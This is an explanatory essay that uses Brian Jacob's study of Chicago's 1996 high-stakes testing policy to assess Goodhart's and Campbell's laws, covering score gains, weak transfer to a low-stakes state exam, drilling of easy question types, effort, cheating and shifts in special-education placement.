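# Brian Jacob's study of high-stakes testing in Chicago as evidence for Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

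## What did Chicago change in 1996, and did the policy raise test scores?

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are closely related claims about what happens to a measurement once people act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote the original as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, two quantities that have moved together for years may stop doing so when a central bank tries to use one to steer the other. People now use the name more loosely, for almost any case in which pushing harder on a metric stops improving what the metric is meant to measure.

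In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law therefore predicts that the indicator becomes a worse guide and that the activity suffers, while Goodhart's wording covers only the effect on the indicator.

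Campbell applied the law to schools. He thought achievement tests might well be useful indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that once the score becomes the aim of teaching, it loses its value as an indicator and distorts the teaching. One of his examples was an experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific questions on the final test. Campbell took such cases seriously but admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

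School systems can provide better evidence than anecdotes. No single test can cover everything a child needs to know in reading or mathematics, so scores and skill can diverge. Districts also keep every child's scores for years. If a district attaches penalties to an existing test on a known date, a researcher can compare scores from before that date, when little depended on them, with scores from after it.

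Brian Jacob, then an economist at Harvard, used the district's own records to study the effects of Chicago's 1996 policy in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002). The *Journal of Public Economics* published the article version in 2005.

### The policy

In 1996 the Chicago Public Schools turned the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS) into a high-stakes test, meaning one whose results bring rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools. The district had given this multiple-choice exam for many years but had placed little emphasis on it in the early 1990s, so the main change was in the consequences of a bad result.

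For pupils, the policy ended "social promotion", the practice of moving children up a grade regardless of what they had learned. Pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 now had to reach a minimum ITBS score in both reading and maths, set at roughly the 20th percentile nationally. Those who fell short went to a six-week summer school and retook the test. Those who failed again were supposed to repeat the grade, except for 15-year-olds, whom the district sent to new "transition" centres. In May 1997, nearly half of the third-graders subject to the rule and about a third of the sixth- and eighth-graders fell short. About two thirds of them passed in August. That autumn the district held back roughly 20 percent of third-graders and 10 to 15 percent of pupils in the two older grades. The Consortium on School Research, a research group at the University of Chicago, reported in its first study of the policy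 that in practice the district promoted some pupils who had failed twice.

The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils scored at or above the national norm in reading. If results then failed to improve, it could dismiss or reassign the staff. In 1996-97 it placed 71 elementary schools on probation, which together had more than 45,000 pupils. The district did not carry out its threat against staff for several years, but teachers and administrators in these schools told researchers as early as 1997 that they were extremely worried about their jobs.

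Many children in special education or bilingual programmes were exempt from testing, but Jacob estimated that the policy directly affected 70 to 80 percent of pupils.

### How to look for an effect without a control group

The policy is hard to study because it took effect in every Chicago school at the same time, which left no unaffected schools in the city for comparison. Jacob therefore had to estimate what scores would have been without it.

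Jacob's data included about 370,000 pupil records from 1993 to 1996 and 397,000 from 1997 to 2000, covering grades 3, 6 and 8. He kept only pupils who were in their grade for the first time, because the new policy made weak pupils repeat a year, which would itself have changed the mix of children in each grade. He also adjusted for each child's race, sex, special education status and earlier test scores, and for characteristics of the school and home neighbourhood, in case Chicago simply had different children after 1996. For instance, an influx of recent immigrants might have lowered scores, and middle-class families returning to the city might have raised them. Jacob used earlier scores from three years before, because the fifth-grade score of a sixth-grader in 1998 would already have been affected by the policy.

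Next came the trend. Jacob fitted a straight line to the cohorts of 1993 to 1996 (a cohort being all the pupils who reached a grade in a given year), then projected it forward to 2000. In simplified form the model is

score = δ × high-stakes + γ × prior trend + β₁ × pupil traits + β₂ × school traits + error

where "high-stakes" switches from 0 to 1 when the policy starts. The quantity of interest is δ, the distance between the scores pupils actually got and the scores the old trend would have led one to expect. Jacob estimated it separately for each grade and year. This step takes care of anything that was already moving scores gradually, such as earlier reforms still working their way through the system. It does so on the assumption that the old trend would have carried on unchanged, which is a fair amount to ask of a line through four cohorts.

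Comparing Chicago's scores with their earlier trend cannot show whether the policy or a sudden outside change raised them. The American economy was booming in the late 1990s, and maths scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey of pupils, rose by about 0.25 standard deviations over the decade. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.) Jacob therefore also compared Chicago with Cincinnati, Gary, Indianapolis, Milwaukee and St. Louis, five Midwestern cities that were exposed to the same economy and federal government but did not introduce a comparable policy in those years.

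The remaining alternative explanations are abrupt changes specific to Chicago. Full-day kindergarten had expanded there in the early 1990s, and its effects could in principle have appeared just as the policy began. Smaller programmes also started after 1996. Jacob reasonably counted them as part of the policy, since most grew out of it, so δ measures their combined effect. The extra resources and closer monitoring given to schools on probation probably contributed little. When Jacob and the economist Lars Lefgren compared schools just on either side of the probation cut-off, they found that this help had no effect on achievement.

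Timing also makes it harder to attribute the gains to the policy, because unadjusted scores began to rise slowly in 1995 or 1996, a little before it took effect. Teachers may have been preparing, since the incoming superintendent had made clear that test scores would count, or something else may already have been raising scores. Jacob dated the policy to 1997 for every grade, although eighth-graders faced the promotion rule from spring 1996, and found that this choice generally made no difference.

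### The gains

Scores rose a good deal, and by 2000 pupils were scoring about 0.30 SD above the projection in maths and 0.20 SD above it in reading. According to *High Stakes in Chicago*, Jacob's summary for general readers in Education Next, the maths gain equalled about a quarter of the gap between Chicago pupils in one grade and those in the next.

Jacob's estimates by grade and year are less tidy than the headline. They show how far ITBS scores stood above the projected level, in SD:

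| Grade and subject | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 maths | −0.081 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.263 |
| Grade 3 reading | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.212 | 0.186 |
| Grade 6 maths | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.154 | 0.326 |
| Grade 6 reading | 0.085 | 0.212 | 0.118 | 0.161 |
| Grade 8 maths | 0.318 | 0.306 | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Grade 8 reading | 0.100 | 0.197 | 0.192 | 0.240 |

Eighth-graders gained most in maths. They also had the most to lose, because those who failed would be held back while their friends went on to high school. Third-graders, however, did worse in maths in 1997, the first year of the policy, than the earlier trend predicted. With a standard error of 0.019, the shortfall is too large to put down to chance differences between pupils. Jacob suggested that first-year results might be anomalous because teachers and pupils were still adjusting, or because that year's version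 of the test was harder for some grades than for others.

The second suggestion also raises doubts about the other estimates in the table. Chicago rotated several versions, or "forms", of the ITBS so that no two consecutive years used the same one. The forms were supposed to be equally difficult, but teachers and administrators acknowledged that they varied slightly. An easy form could therefore have raised the estimate for one year, just as a hard form may have lowered it for another.

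Comparing only years that used an identical form avoids this problem. Pupils took Form L in 1994, 1996 and 1998. For eighth-grade maths in 1998, the main estimate is a gain of 0.306 SD. Using only Form L years, it falls to 0.252, or to 0.215 if the model also includes a prior trend. The reading estimate falls from 0.197 to 0.164 or 0.139. The estimated gains therefore shrink by between a sixth and a third, but the remaining gain in maths is still more than ten times its standard error. Jacob reported similar results for other grades and years.

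Other changes to the method affected the estimate less. Adding back pupils whose scores the district had left out of its official reports barely changed the eighth-grade maths figure (0.304), which matters because schools had an obvious reason to exclude weak pupils. Allowing for fixed differences between schools also made little difference (0.299). Dropping the trend line reduced the figure to 0.257. Observed maths scores had fallen slightly before 1996, so continuing that trend predicts lower scores for later cohorts and makes their estimated gains larger.

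The estimates for 1999 and 2000 need more caution than the earlier ones. Eighth-graders in 2000 had been sixth-graders in 1998, when the promotion rule already applied. The weakest of those sixth-graders had been held back and were not yet in eighth grade, and some who reached it on time had attended summer school, which raises later scores by itself. The later estimates include the study's best-known results, the gains "by 2000", and Jacob advised reading them as upper bounds on what the incentives achieved.

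Chicago's scores rose by about 0.35 SD more in maths and 0.25 SD more in reading than scores in the five other cities. Scores in Chicago and the other cities moved closely together from 1993 to 1996 and diverged in 1997, when Chicago's climbed and the others stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence against a national cause, but weaker evidence of the exact size of the gain. When Jacob allowed for each city's prior trend, the maths estimate was 0.330 SD with a standard error of 0.136, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.60.

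### Who gained, and for how long

Gains were largest in the schools most at risk of sanctions, as one would expect if the threat of sanctions drove them. In sixth-grade maths, pupils in schools where under 20 percent had been meeting national reading norms gained 0.159 SD more than similar pupils in schools where over 40 percent had. There is no particular reason why a booming economy would have raised scores most in the schools closest to probation. Roderick, Jacob and Bryk (2002), in *The Impact of High-Stakes Testing in Chicago on Student Achievement*, compared each child's score with the score predicted from that child's own earlier growth. They too found substantial increases, larger in previously low-achieving schools and smaller for third-graders in reading. Because Jacob co-wrote this study and it used scores from the same city, it is more a check on the method than an independent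 replication.

The pattern is weaker among individual pupils. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, point out that counting how many pupils pass a cutoff rewards schools for concentrating on children near it and gives them little reason to spend extra time on those far above or below. Jacob found that pupils between the 10th and 50th percentiles improved more than classmates at either extreme, but these differences were considerably smaller than those between schools, and he concluded that the response had come mostly from whole schools.

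It is less clear that the effect kept growing. Jacob read his estimates as rising from 1997 to 2000, but that fits maths better than reading, since sixth-grade reading peaked in 1998. Easton, Rosenkranz and Bryk (2001), in *Annual CPS Test Trend Review, 2000*, likewise found that maths scores were still improving at every age in spring 2000, while reading had flattened for children aged 9 to 12 and had begun to fall at some ages. According to FairTest's *Chicago Research Criticizes Retention, Test-Driven “Improvement”*, Anthony Bryk later saw a burst of learning in the year the district announced the policy and no further improvement in productivity after that. FairTest campaigns against heavy reliance on standardised tests, so it may have quoted him selectively. Still, Jacob and Bryk could both be right. If each year under the policy added the same extra amount to scores, schools would not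 be getting better at teaching from year to year, but scores would keep rising as later cohorts spent more years under the policy. Jacob could not separate the effect of longer exposure from that of schools getting better at responding to the policy, because the whole district had started at once.

### Three explanations for a higher score

The policy very probably raised ITBS scores, by about 0.2 SD or a little more in maths and somewhat less in reading. Higher scores don't by themselves show that Chicago's children had learned more. Jacob and the economist Steven Levitt found that cheating in classrooms increased substantially after 1996, but they estimated that it could account for only an extremely small part of the gains.

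Jacob set out to separate three other explanations for the gains. First, pupils might have become better at reading and mathematics in general. Their scores should then also have risen on the Illinois Goals Assessment Program (IGAP), the state exam that Chicago pupils continued to take with much less at stake. Second, they might have acquired test-specific skills, which raise the score on one test by more than they raise mastery of the subject. Those gains should be concentrated in the types of question that the ITBS emphasises and that teachers find easy to drill. Third, pupils might have tried harder on the day. A twelve-year-old is likely to concentrate more on an exam when the result determines whether they spend the summer in school. The extra effort should show in fewer questions left blank and better answers near the end of the paper, where tired pupils tend to give up.

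All three could be true at once. Jacob had no direct measure of test preparation or effort, so he had to infer them from where the extra correct answers appeared.

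## Did the gains carry over to another test, and what were they made of?

Jacob expected that a general improvement in reading and maths would show up only partly on the lower-stakes IGAP, because any two tests sample a subject differently.

The ITBS and the IGAP were both timed, multiple-choice exams, but the IGAP reportedly put somewhat more weight on critical thinking and problem-solving. It had fewer computation questions, and those were presented within a sentence or a word problem. Its reading section had fewer but longer passages, and its questions could have several correct answers.

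### The comparison with other Illinois districts

The state published average IGAP scores for each school and grade, so Jacob had to work with school averages rather than individual children's scores. His comparison runs from 1993 to 1998 because Illinois introduced a new exam in 1999. It therefore covers only two years of the policy and has no IGAP scores to compare with the large ITBS gains of 1999 and 2000.

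Jacob looked for Illinois districts like Chicago using 1990 data on enrolment, the share of poor pupils, the share of minority pupils and test scores. He kept the districts that fell in the most extreme tenth of the state on at least three of these four measures, which gave him 34 besides Chicago, including East St. Louis, Joliet and Peoria. Other ways of choosing districts produced similar results, but none of the districts closely matched Chicago, which had the highest enrolment of the state's 840 elementary districts and ranked 830th in achievement.

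In 1993 Chicago scored between 0.40 and 0.80 SD below these districts on the IGAP, and the gap narrowed over the next few years. These SDs measure the spread of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores, so the 2002 IGAP figures are not on the same scale as the ITBS gains. In grades 3 and 6 the narrowing began before the policy and did not speed up in 1997. In grade 8 the trend shows some break from 1996, especially in reading.

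Scores can rise after a reform without breaking from their earlier trend. If a district was catching up by 0.05 SD a year both before and after a reform, its pupils would be doing better than ever, but the estimated effect of the reform would be zero. Chicago's younger pupils were in roughly that position. Once Jacob allowed for each district's earlier trend and for changes in its schools, the 2002 working paper's estimates of the policy's effect on IGAP scores were slightly negative overall.

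The earlier trends also help to explain why the two tests seem to disagree so sharply. Before 1996, Chicago's ITBS maths scores had been slipping a little, while its IGAP scores had been climbing. Measured against those trends, a similar rise afterwards would count as a large effect on the ITBS and as little or none on the IGAP. In Education Next, Jacob noted that scores on both exams improved by roughly the same amount between the beginning and end of the decade. He thought the data did not necessarily support the conclusion that the gains were general, which this comparison might suggest, or that the ITBS gains were mostly score inflation (scores rising by more than what the test is supposed to measure), which the trends might suggest.

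The IGAP is hard to use as a comparison because, until the mid-1990s, it was arguably the higher-stakes exam. Local newspapers compared schools by their IGAP results every year, the state began sending individual pupils' scores to schools and parents after 1993, and in 1995 it started using the results to put weak schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier rise in IGAP scores may therefore have been a response to pressure. If teachers then shifted their attention to the ITBS, IGAP scores could have fallen below their old trend even while children's general skills kept improving.

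Results also differed by schools' achievement level. IGAP scores in Chicago's highest-achieving schools fell by 0.13 to 0.14 SD relative to the city's own trend, while those in its lowest-achieving schools showed no statistically significant change. When Jacob compared low-scoring schools in Chicago with those in the other districts, Chicago's were 0.318 SD ahead in reading.

Only that last figure, 0.318, suggests real carry-over. None of the other five estimates in the same comparison differs significantly from zero, including the one for maths in the same group of schools (0.050, with a standard error of 0.115). Reading scores in Chicago's weakest schools also didn't rise above their own earlier trend (the estimate is −0.047). Jacob grouped the schools a little differently in the two analyses, so the estimates aren't exactly comparable, but much of the 0.318 probably comes from low-scoring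 schools elsewhere falling behind.

### How the finding changed between 2002 and 2005

In the abstract of the 2002 working paper, Jacob wrote that the ITBS gains "did not lead to comparable gains on a state-administered, low-stakes exam", without distinguishing between grades. In the abstract of the 2005 article, he restricted the claim to "younger students". He was also more tentative about the causes in 2005, writing that an item-level analysis "suggests" that test-specific skills and effort had largely driven the gains, after writing in 2002 that he could "demonstrate" this.

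The change of wording reflects the journal article's estimates. *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011), a review by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reports the article's estimates of the effect on IGAP scores after two years. The effect was about 0.2 SD in both subjects for eighth-graders, but either negative or small and not statistically significant for third- and sixth-graders. The council's average across grades, subjects and versions of the model was 0.04 SD, which is a poor summary of the effect in any one grade. In a direct comparison of maths results, the average effect was 0.11 SD on the ITBS and 0.04 SD on the IGAP. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, likewise interpreted the article as showing that general skills had improved among older pupils but not among younger ones.

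Part of the difference may depend on when the policy is assumed to have started. In 2002 Jacob fitted the pre-policy IGAP trend through 1996 and treated 1997 and 1998 as the policy years. But the promotion rule reached eighth-graders in spring 1996. If they responded immediately, the pre-policy trend would look steeper and the later gain smaller. Jacob noted in a footnote that this was one case where the earlier start for eighth grade did seem to matter.

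Based on two years of data, Chicago's gains did not carry over to the other test in grades 3 and 6. In grade 8, which also had the largest ITBS gains in maths, scores rose on both tests. The grade 8 result still doesn't prove broader learning. The National Research Council pointed out that teachers who concentrate on the parts of a subject that are easy to test can distort low-stakes results as well as high-stakes ones. Thirteen-year-olds who had learned to take one exam seriously may also have tried harder on the other.

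### Why two tests can disagree

By 2003 Jacob had set out several reasons for caution in Education Next. The first was that the ITBS put more weight on computation and the IGAP on problem-solving, so a real improvement in arithmetic would raise ITBS scores more than IGAP scores. Scores on the two tests had already moved differently before the policy, which suggested to him that the tests measured somewhat different things.

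Changes in effort also make the two tests hard to compare. Pupils almost certainly began trying harder on the ITBS after 1996, but nobody knows how their effort on the IGAP changed. The new climate around testing might have made them more careful with every exam, or teachers and pupils might have decided that the IGAP no longer mattered and put less effort into it. In the second case, ITBS scores would have grown faster even if the two tests had been identical and pupils had learned only general skills.

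A researcher could deal with the content problem by reweighting the questions to work out what IGAP scores would have been if both exams had contained the same mix. Jacob could not do this because Illinois did not release IGAP results question by question. He concluded that it was "extremely difficult" to know what to expect even under the best of circumstances.

Jacob later found the missing kind of data in Texas. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (Jacob, 2007) uses results for individual questions on both the state's high-stakes test and the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the low-stakes federal survey. Differences in format and in the skills tested explained why fourth-graders had improved more on the state test, but not why eighth-graders had. This shows that differences in content can fully explain such a gap in one grade but not in another, though it doesn't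 settle what happened in Chicago.

### Which maths questions improved

Jacob had no IGAP questions to compare, so he analysed the ITBS alone. In maths, the questions that were easy to drill, or more common on the ITBS than on the IGAP, covered computation and basic number concepts such as place value, negative numbers and ordering numbers.

He used only the three Form L years, 1994, 1996 and 1998, so that he could compare answers to identical questions. For each question he calculated the proportion of pupils who got it right in each year. The model, simplified, is

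share correct = a + b × 1998 + c × (basic skill × 1998) + d × (position × 1998) + difficulty + grade + error

where "1998" is 1 for the year under the policy and 0 for the two earlier years. The coefficient b gives the gain on a complex question, such as estimation, data interpretation or a word problem, and c gives the extra gain on a basic one. Position is the fifth of the exam in which the question appears. Difficulty is the share of a national sample who answered the question correctly, and Jacob also let its effect change in 1998. Without these adjustments one might mistake an improvement on easy questions, or on early ones, for an improvement in a particular skill.

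Complex questions improved by an estimated 1.7 percentage points (b). Basic questions improved by an estimated 2.2 points more (c), for a total of 3.9, more than twice the gain on complex ones. The extra gain on basic questions is quite reliable, with a standard error of 0.5 points, but the gain on complex questions has a standard error of 1.1 points and could be zero.

A finer classification gives a clearer idea of what pupils had learned to do. These are the estimated gains for some of the question types, in percentage points:

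| Type of question | Jacob's group | Gain by 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation with fractions | Basic | 5.7 |
| Probability and statistics | Basic | 4.6 |
| Computation with whole numbers | Basic | 3.5 |
| Standard rounding | Complex | 3.3 |
| Reading amounts from a chart or table | Complex | 3.3 |
| Single-step word problems | Complex | 1.8 |
| Multiple-step word problems | Complex | 1.2 |
| Interpreting relationships in a chart or table | Complex | 1.1 |
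| Measurement | Basic | 0.7 |
| Using strategies to solve word problems | Complex | 0.3 |

The differences between most of these and whole-number computation have standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so the exact order means little. Rounding and reading a number off a chart count as complex skills, yet pupils improved on them almost as much as on ordinary sums. Both are short procedures that a teacher can demonstrate and a class can practise. Interpreting the same chart, or deciding how to attack a word problem, is harder to drill, and pupils improved much less on those. The idea that teachers concentrated on what was easiest to teach fits these results better than it fits the broad division between basic and complex skills.

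The contrast is weaker in the figures Jacob gave in Education Next a year later. Pupils improved by 7.1 points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, compared with 4.3 on problem-solving and roughly 5.5 on data interpretation and estimation. These appear to be plain averages, not adjusted for a question's difficulty or its position in the exam. If so, they include any gains pupils made on late or difficult questions of every type. The 2002 model counts those gains separately, so its 1.7 points are the improvement on a complex question in the first fifth of the exam.

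The gap between basic and complex skills is much the same in both versions. It is 2.2 points in the model and between 1.3 and 2.8 points in the plain figures, depending on which question types one compares. The versions differ in the gain that all the questions share, which affects the ratio. If a few points are added to both 1.7 and 3.9, "more than twice as much" becomes "somewhat more". It is safer to say that basic skills improved by about two percentage points more than complex ones.

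How much of the IGAP puzzle test content can explain depends on whether the plain or the adjusted figures are the better guide. If the plain figures are better, even an exam made up entirely of ITBS-style word problems should have shown a gain well over half as large as the one in computation. The difference in content could then explain a smaller rise on the IGAP, but hardly why there was no effect in grades 3 and 6. Effort, format or the assumption about earlier trends would have to explain the rest. If the adjusted figures are better, content could explain most of the puzzle.

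This analysis compares 1998 with two earlier years and, unlike the main ITBS estimates, makes no allowance for a trend already under way. It also cannot show how teachers produced the gains. Neal, drawing on work by the testing expert Daniel Koretz, distinguished between narrowing instruction to the topics that a test stresses and coaching, which raises a score without improving mastery of the subject. As an example of coaching, he described two Arizona districts where teachers set fewer writing assignments and instead had pupils look for mistakes in prepared passages, as the test did. A Chicago teacher who spent an extra month on fractions and one who rehearsed the ITBS's way of asking about fractions could have produced the same pattern in the data. Jacob did have some evidence from teachers. In a dissertation based on survey data, R. L. Tepper concluded that after 1996 teachers did more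 ITBS-specific preparation and matched their lessons more closely to the exam.

In the 2003 figures in Education Next, schools at every level improved more in computation and number concepts than in other areas. Low-achieving schools also improved in problem-solving and data analysis, while higher-achieving schools made little or no progress in those areas. This suggests that the weakest schools did not do the most drilling, even though they were closest to probation. It also agrees with the IGAP results, in which Chicago's top schools fell below their earlier trend and its weakest schools did not.

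### Guessing and stamina

In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on questions about facts, inferences and the author's viewpoint. Jacob inferred that test preparation had mattered less here, perhaps because it is hard to aim primary-school reading lessons at particular kinds of question, or because children learn much of their reading outside school. Effort on the day of the test remained a possible explanation for the gains.

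The simplest way to try harder on a test is to answer every question. The ITBS had no penalty for wrong answers, yet before the policy nearly 38 percent of pupils left at least one question blank in maths and about 20 percent did in reading. After the policy, more pupils finished. Among eighth-graders, the share who completed the maths exam rose from 58 percent in 1994 to nearly 63 percent in 1998.

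Guessing cannot have contributed much to the gains, however. Between 1994 and 1998 the proportion of questions that pupils answered rose by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points. A random answer to a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so guessing on another 1.5 percent of the questions would add less than half a point to the share correct. Accuracy on the questions that pupils answered also rose by 4 to 5 points, whereas it would have stayed flat or fallen if guessing explained all the gains. The same pattern held among the lowest-achieving pupils, who had left the most blanks. Jacob calculated that guessing could explain only 10 to 15 percent of the gains even if every additional answer was a random guess.

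He found more support for what he called "stamina", the ability to keep concentrating to the end. After adjustment for difficulty, pupils improved in reading by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the exam and 6.7 points on the last, and the gains in between rose fairly steadily. The extra 3.1 points at the end have a standard error of 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be from under half a point to nearly 6.

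In maths, a question's position made no difference. Jacob attributed this to the exam's several short sections, which gave pupils less time to flag. That is plausible, but it means that the evidence for stamina comes only from reading. Better performance at the end of the reading exam could also reflect an improvement in reading itself, the kind of general skill one would hope to see. The exam was timed, so a child who had become a faster reader would have more time left for the last passages.

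## How strongly does the study support Goodhart's and Campbell's laws?

In grades 3 and 6, Chicago's gains on the ITBS did not carry over to the IGAP. This looks like a clear case of Goodhart's law only if we assume that real learning would have raised both scores by similar amounts.

### What a second test should show

Jacob drew on the multitask model, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. It describes a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured duties gives the worker a reason to put more effort into them and, if time is short, less into the others. In a school, the measured duties are teaching whatever the test covers, while the unmeasured ones might include teaching essay-writing, running science experiments and keeping children curious.

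As an invented example, suppose that maths consists only of computation and problem-solving, and that a pupil's skill in each equals the effort put into teaching it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Test A, the high-stakes test, is mostly computation, while Test B is mostly problem-solving.

A = 0.8 × computation + 0.2 × problem-solving

B = 0.3 × computation + 0.7 × problem-solving

| Invented case | Computation effort | Problem-solving effort | Test A | Test B |
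|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the stakes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Teachers add effort on computation | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Teachers move effort to computation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

When teachers put more effort into computation without cutting back on anything else, scores rise by 0.24 on test A but only 0.09 on test B, even though pupils have lost nothing. When teachers take the extra effort from problem-solving, scores still rise by 0.18 on test A but fall by 0.12 on test B. The two cases are hard to tell apart from test A scores alone.

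We should therefore expect a smaller gain on the second test even when pupils have really learned. No gain at all is more worrying, because in the example test B stays flat only if problem-solving effort drops by about 0.13, a little under half of the gain in computation.

Measured against earlier trends, grades 3 and 6 in Chicago were close to that flat result or below it. But Jacob found no sign that problem-solving had worsened. Pupils did at least as well on the ITBS's complex questions in 1998 as before, and the city's IGAP scores kept rising in absolute terms, which he thought might mean there had been no substantial trade-off between skills. The example also leaves out changes in effort on exam day.

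### Did the score lose its meaning?

Goodhart's law concerns how much people can learn from a score. Anyone who took the whole jump in ITBS scores after 1996 for better reading and maths would probably have been wrong, because part of it seems to have come from practice on the most common kinds of question and part from pupils concentrating harder. The scores became less informative, but this is hardly the collapse that Goodhart's law describes. The link between the two tests was already loose before the policy. Jacob also compared averages over time, so his results don't show whether the ITBS still ranked pupils correctly. If every class had drilled fractions equally, scores across the city would have been too high, but a child who scored well would still have known more than one who scored badly.

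Jacob and Daniel Koretz disagreed about how much this loss matters. In Education Next, Jacob quoted Koretz as saying that when scores rise, pupils have clearly got better at the material in the test, but that this is "of no interest" unless it shows greater mastery of the whole subject. Similarly, the answers of a thousand people in an opinion poll matter mainly as a guide to everyone else's.

Jacob asked in reply whether it really didn't matter if children got better at adding fractions, interpreting line graphs or finding the main idea of a passage. He proposed calling a gain meaningful if it came from greater understanding and mattered educationally, even if it did not carry over to other exams. Gains from cheating or better exam conditions would not meet this standard. Gains from working harder during the year would, but he was less sure about gains from concentrating harder during the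 exam. Children arguably benefit from learning to try hard when it counts, but the higher score would still reflect effort rather than understanding.

Koretz was right about what one can infer from a score, which is what Goodhart's law is about. If officials use the ITBS to judge how well children know maths, a gain confined to fractions misleads them, however useful fractions are. Jacob's standard is better for deciding whether the children benefited, but his Chicago data do not separate understanding from coaching, so they cannot show that the gains met that standard.

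In their paper on variants of Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four types, which helps to narrow down what went wrong. In regressional cases, choosing whatever scores highest also means choosing whatever got lucky. In extremal cases, the link between metric and goal holds over the usual range but breaks far outside it. In causal cases, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal. In adversarial cases, people with their own aims respond to a metric that someone else is using.

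Chicago best fits the adversarial family of Goodhart effects, in which people's aims differ but need not be bad. The district wanted children to learn, while teachers and pupils also wanted to avoid probation and summer school, and anything that raised ITBS scores would help them do so. Some of the response also fits the causal family, since staying alert until the last page can raise a score without adding to what a child knows. Luck explains little, because Jacob averaged over tens of thousands of pupils whom nobody had selected for scoring well. The scores were not extreme either, since the average Chicago pupil was still below the national norm after the policy.

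### What schools did differently

Under Campbell's law, pressure on an indicator also distorts the activity it is meant to measure, and Jacob had more direct evidence for this. The ITBS included science and social studies, which did not count towards promotion or probation. Among fourth- and eighth-graders, he estimated gains of 0.234 SD in maths and 0.172 SD in reading, compared with 0.075 SD in science and 0.050 SD in social studies.

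Scores also rose in the subjects that didn't count, but by much less. Better reading may have helped, since a child has to read the questions in a science exam. Jacob compared 1996 with 1997 for fourth grade and with 1998 for eighth grade, without allowing for earlier trends, so he could not say whether science would have improved faster if the district had not changed the stakes. For children who had previously scored below the 10th percentile, however, his estimates imply almost no gain in science or social studies, whichever kind of school they attended. He took this as a sign that schools were shifting resources between subjects, particularly for low-achieving pupils.

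Schools also changed which pupils counted. Many children in special education either skipped the ITBS or took it without the result affecting their promotion or their school's probation status. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by an estimated 1 to 3 percentage points, a relative increase of 14 to 24 percent. The increase was concentrated in the lowest-achieving schools. Among sixth-graders in the bottom quarter nationally, placements rose by 50 percent in those schools, by about 32 percent in the middle group and not at all in the highest-achieving schools. One would expect this pattern if schools made the placements to avoid probation. However, the placements accounted for little of the rise in scores.

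Teachers could also hold a weak pupil back before a grade with a promotion test, which gave the child an extra year to prepare. Before the policy, schools held back a little over 1 percent of pupils in grades 4, 5 and 7. In 1997 the rate in those grades was two and a half to three times as high. The rate doubled in second grade and rose by a third in first grade. Some teachers may have agreed with the district that schools had been promoting too many unprepared children, and the rates had begun to rise in 1996. But the later pattern suggests that teachers were planning ahead for the tests. After 1997 the rate fell in most of these grades, as might be expected because teachers rarely hold the same child back twice, but it kept rising in first grade, where few children had already repeated a year.

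Neal and Schanzenbach also found signs that schools were rationing attention. They compared Chicago pupils who took the same exam just before and just after the 1996 reform and who had similar scores in an earlier grade. Fifth-graders in the middle of the range did better than expected in 1998, while those at the bottom did no better or slightly worse. Fifth grade had no promotion test, so schools gained only by getting children over the national norm, which the weakest had little chance of reaching. Sixth-graders also had to meet a much lower cutoff for promotion. They generally gained more than fifth-graders at every level, and the estimates for the weakest were never negative. Neal and Schanzenbach cite a case study of a Chicago school that chose pupils near the cutoffs for a new after-school programme.

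Cheating corrupts both the score and the teaching, so it fits Campbell's law more plainly than any of these responses. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) searched Chicago pupils' answers to individual test questions in grades 3 to 7 for classrooms that met two criteria. Scores jumped one year and grew very little the next, as they would if the pupils had never learned the material. The answers also looked suspicious, for example because many children in the class gave the same block of answers, or because pupils got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Unusual score changes and suspicious answers can each occur by chance, so the researchers estimated how often both would occur together without cheating and counted only the excess.

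Jacob and Steven Levitt found serious cheating by teachers or administrators in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year, or about 200 classrooms. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils and did not rise in the others. The true rate was probably higher, because their method mainly detects altered answer sheets and is unlikely to detect other forms of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

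Even so, cheating can explain little of the total gain. Some cheating predated 1996, and only an increase in it could have raised scores afterwards. Under the deliberately extreme assumption that all of the cheating in 5 percent of classrooms was new and raised scores there by a full SD, the city's average would rise by 0.05 SD, compared with estimated gains of 0.2 to 0.3 SD by 2000.

The evidence that schools changed their behaviour is stronger than the evidence that the changes harmed children. Altering answer sheets plainly corrupts schooling, but extra reading time for a child who can barely read may be sensible, even if it leaves less time for social studies. Jacob noted the lack of good evidence on the long-term effects of special education or of repeating a grade, and one study he cited found that special education modestly raised achievement.

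### Evidence from other school systems

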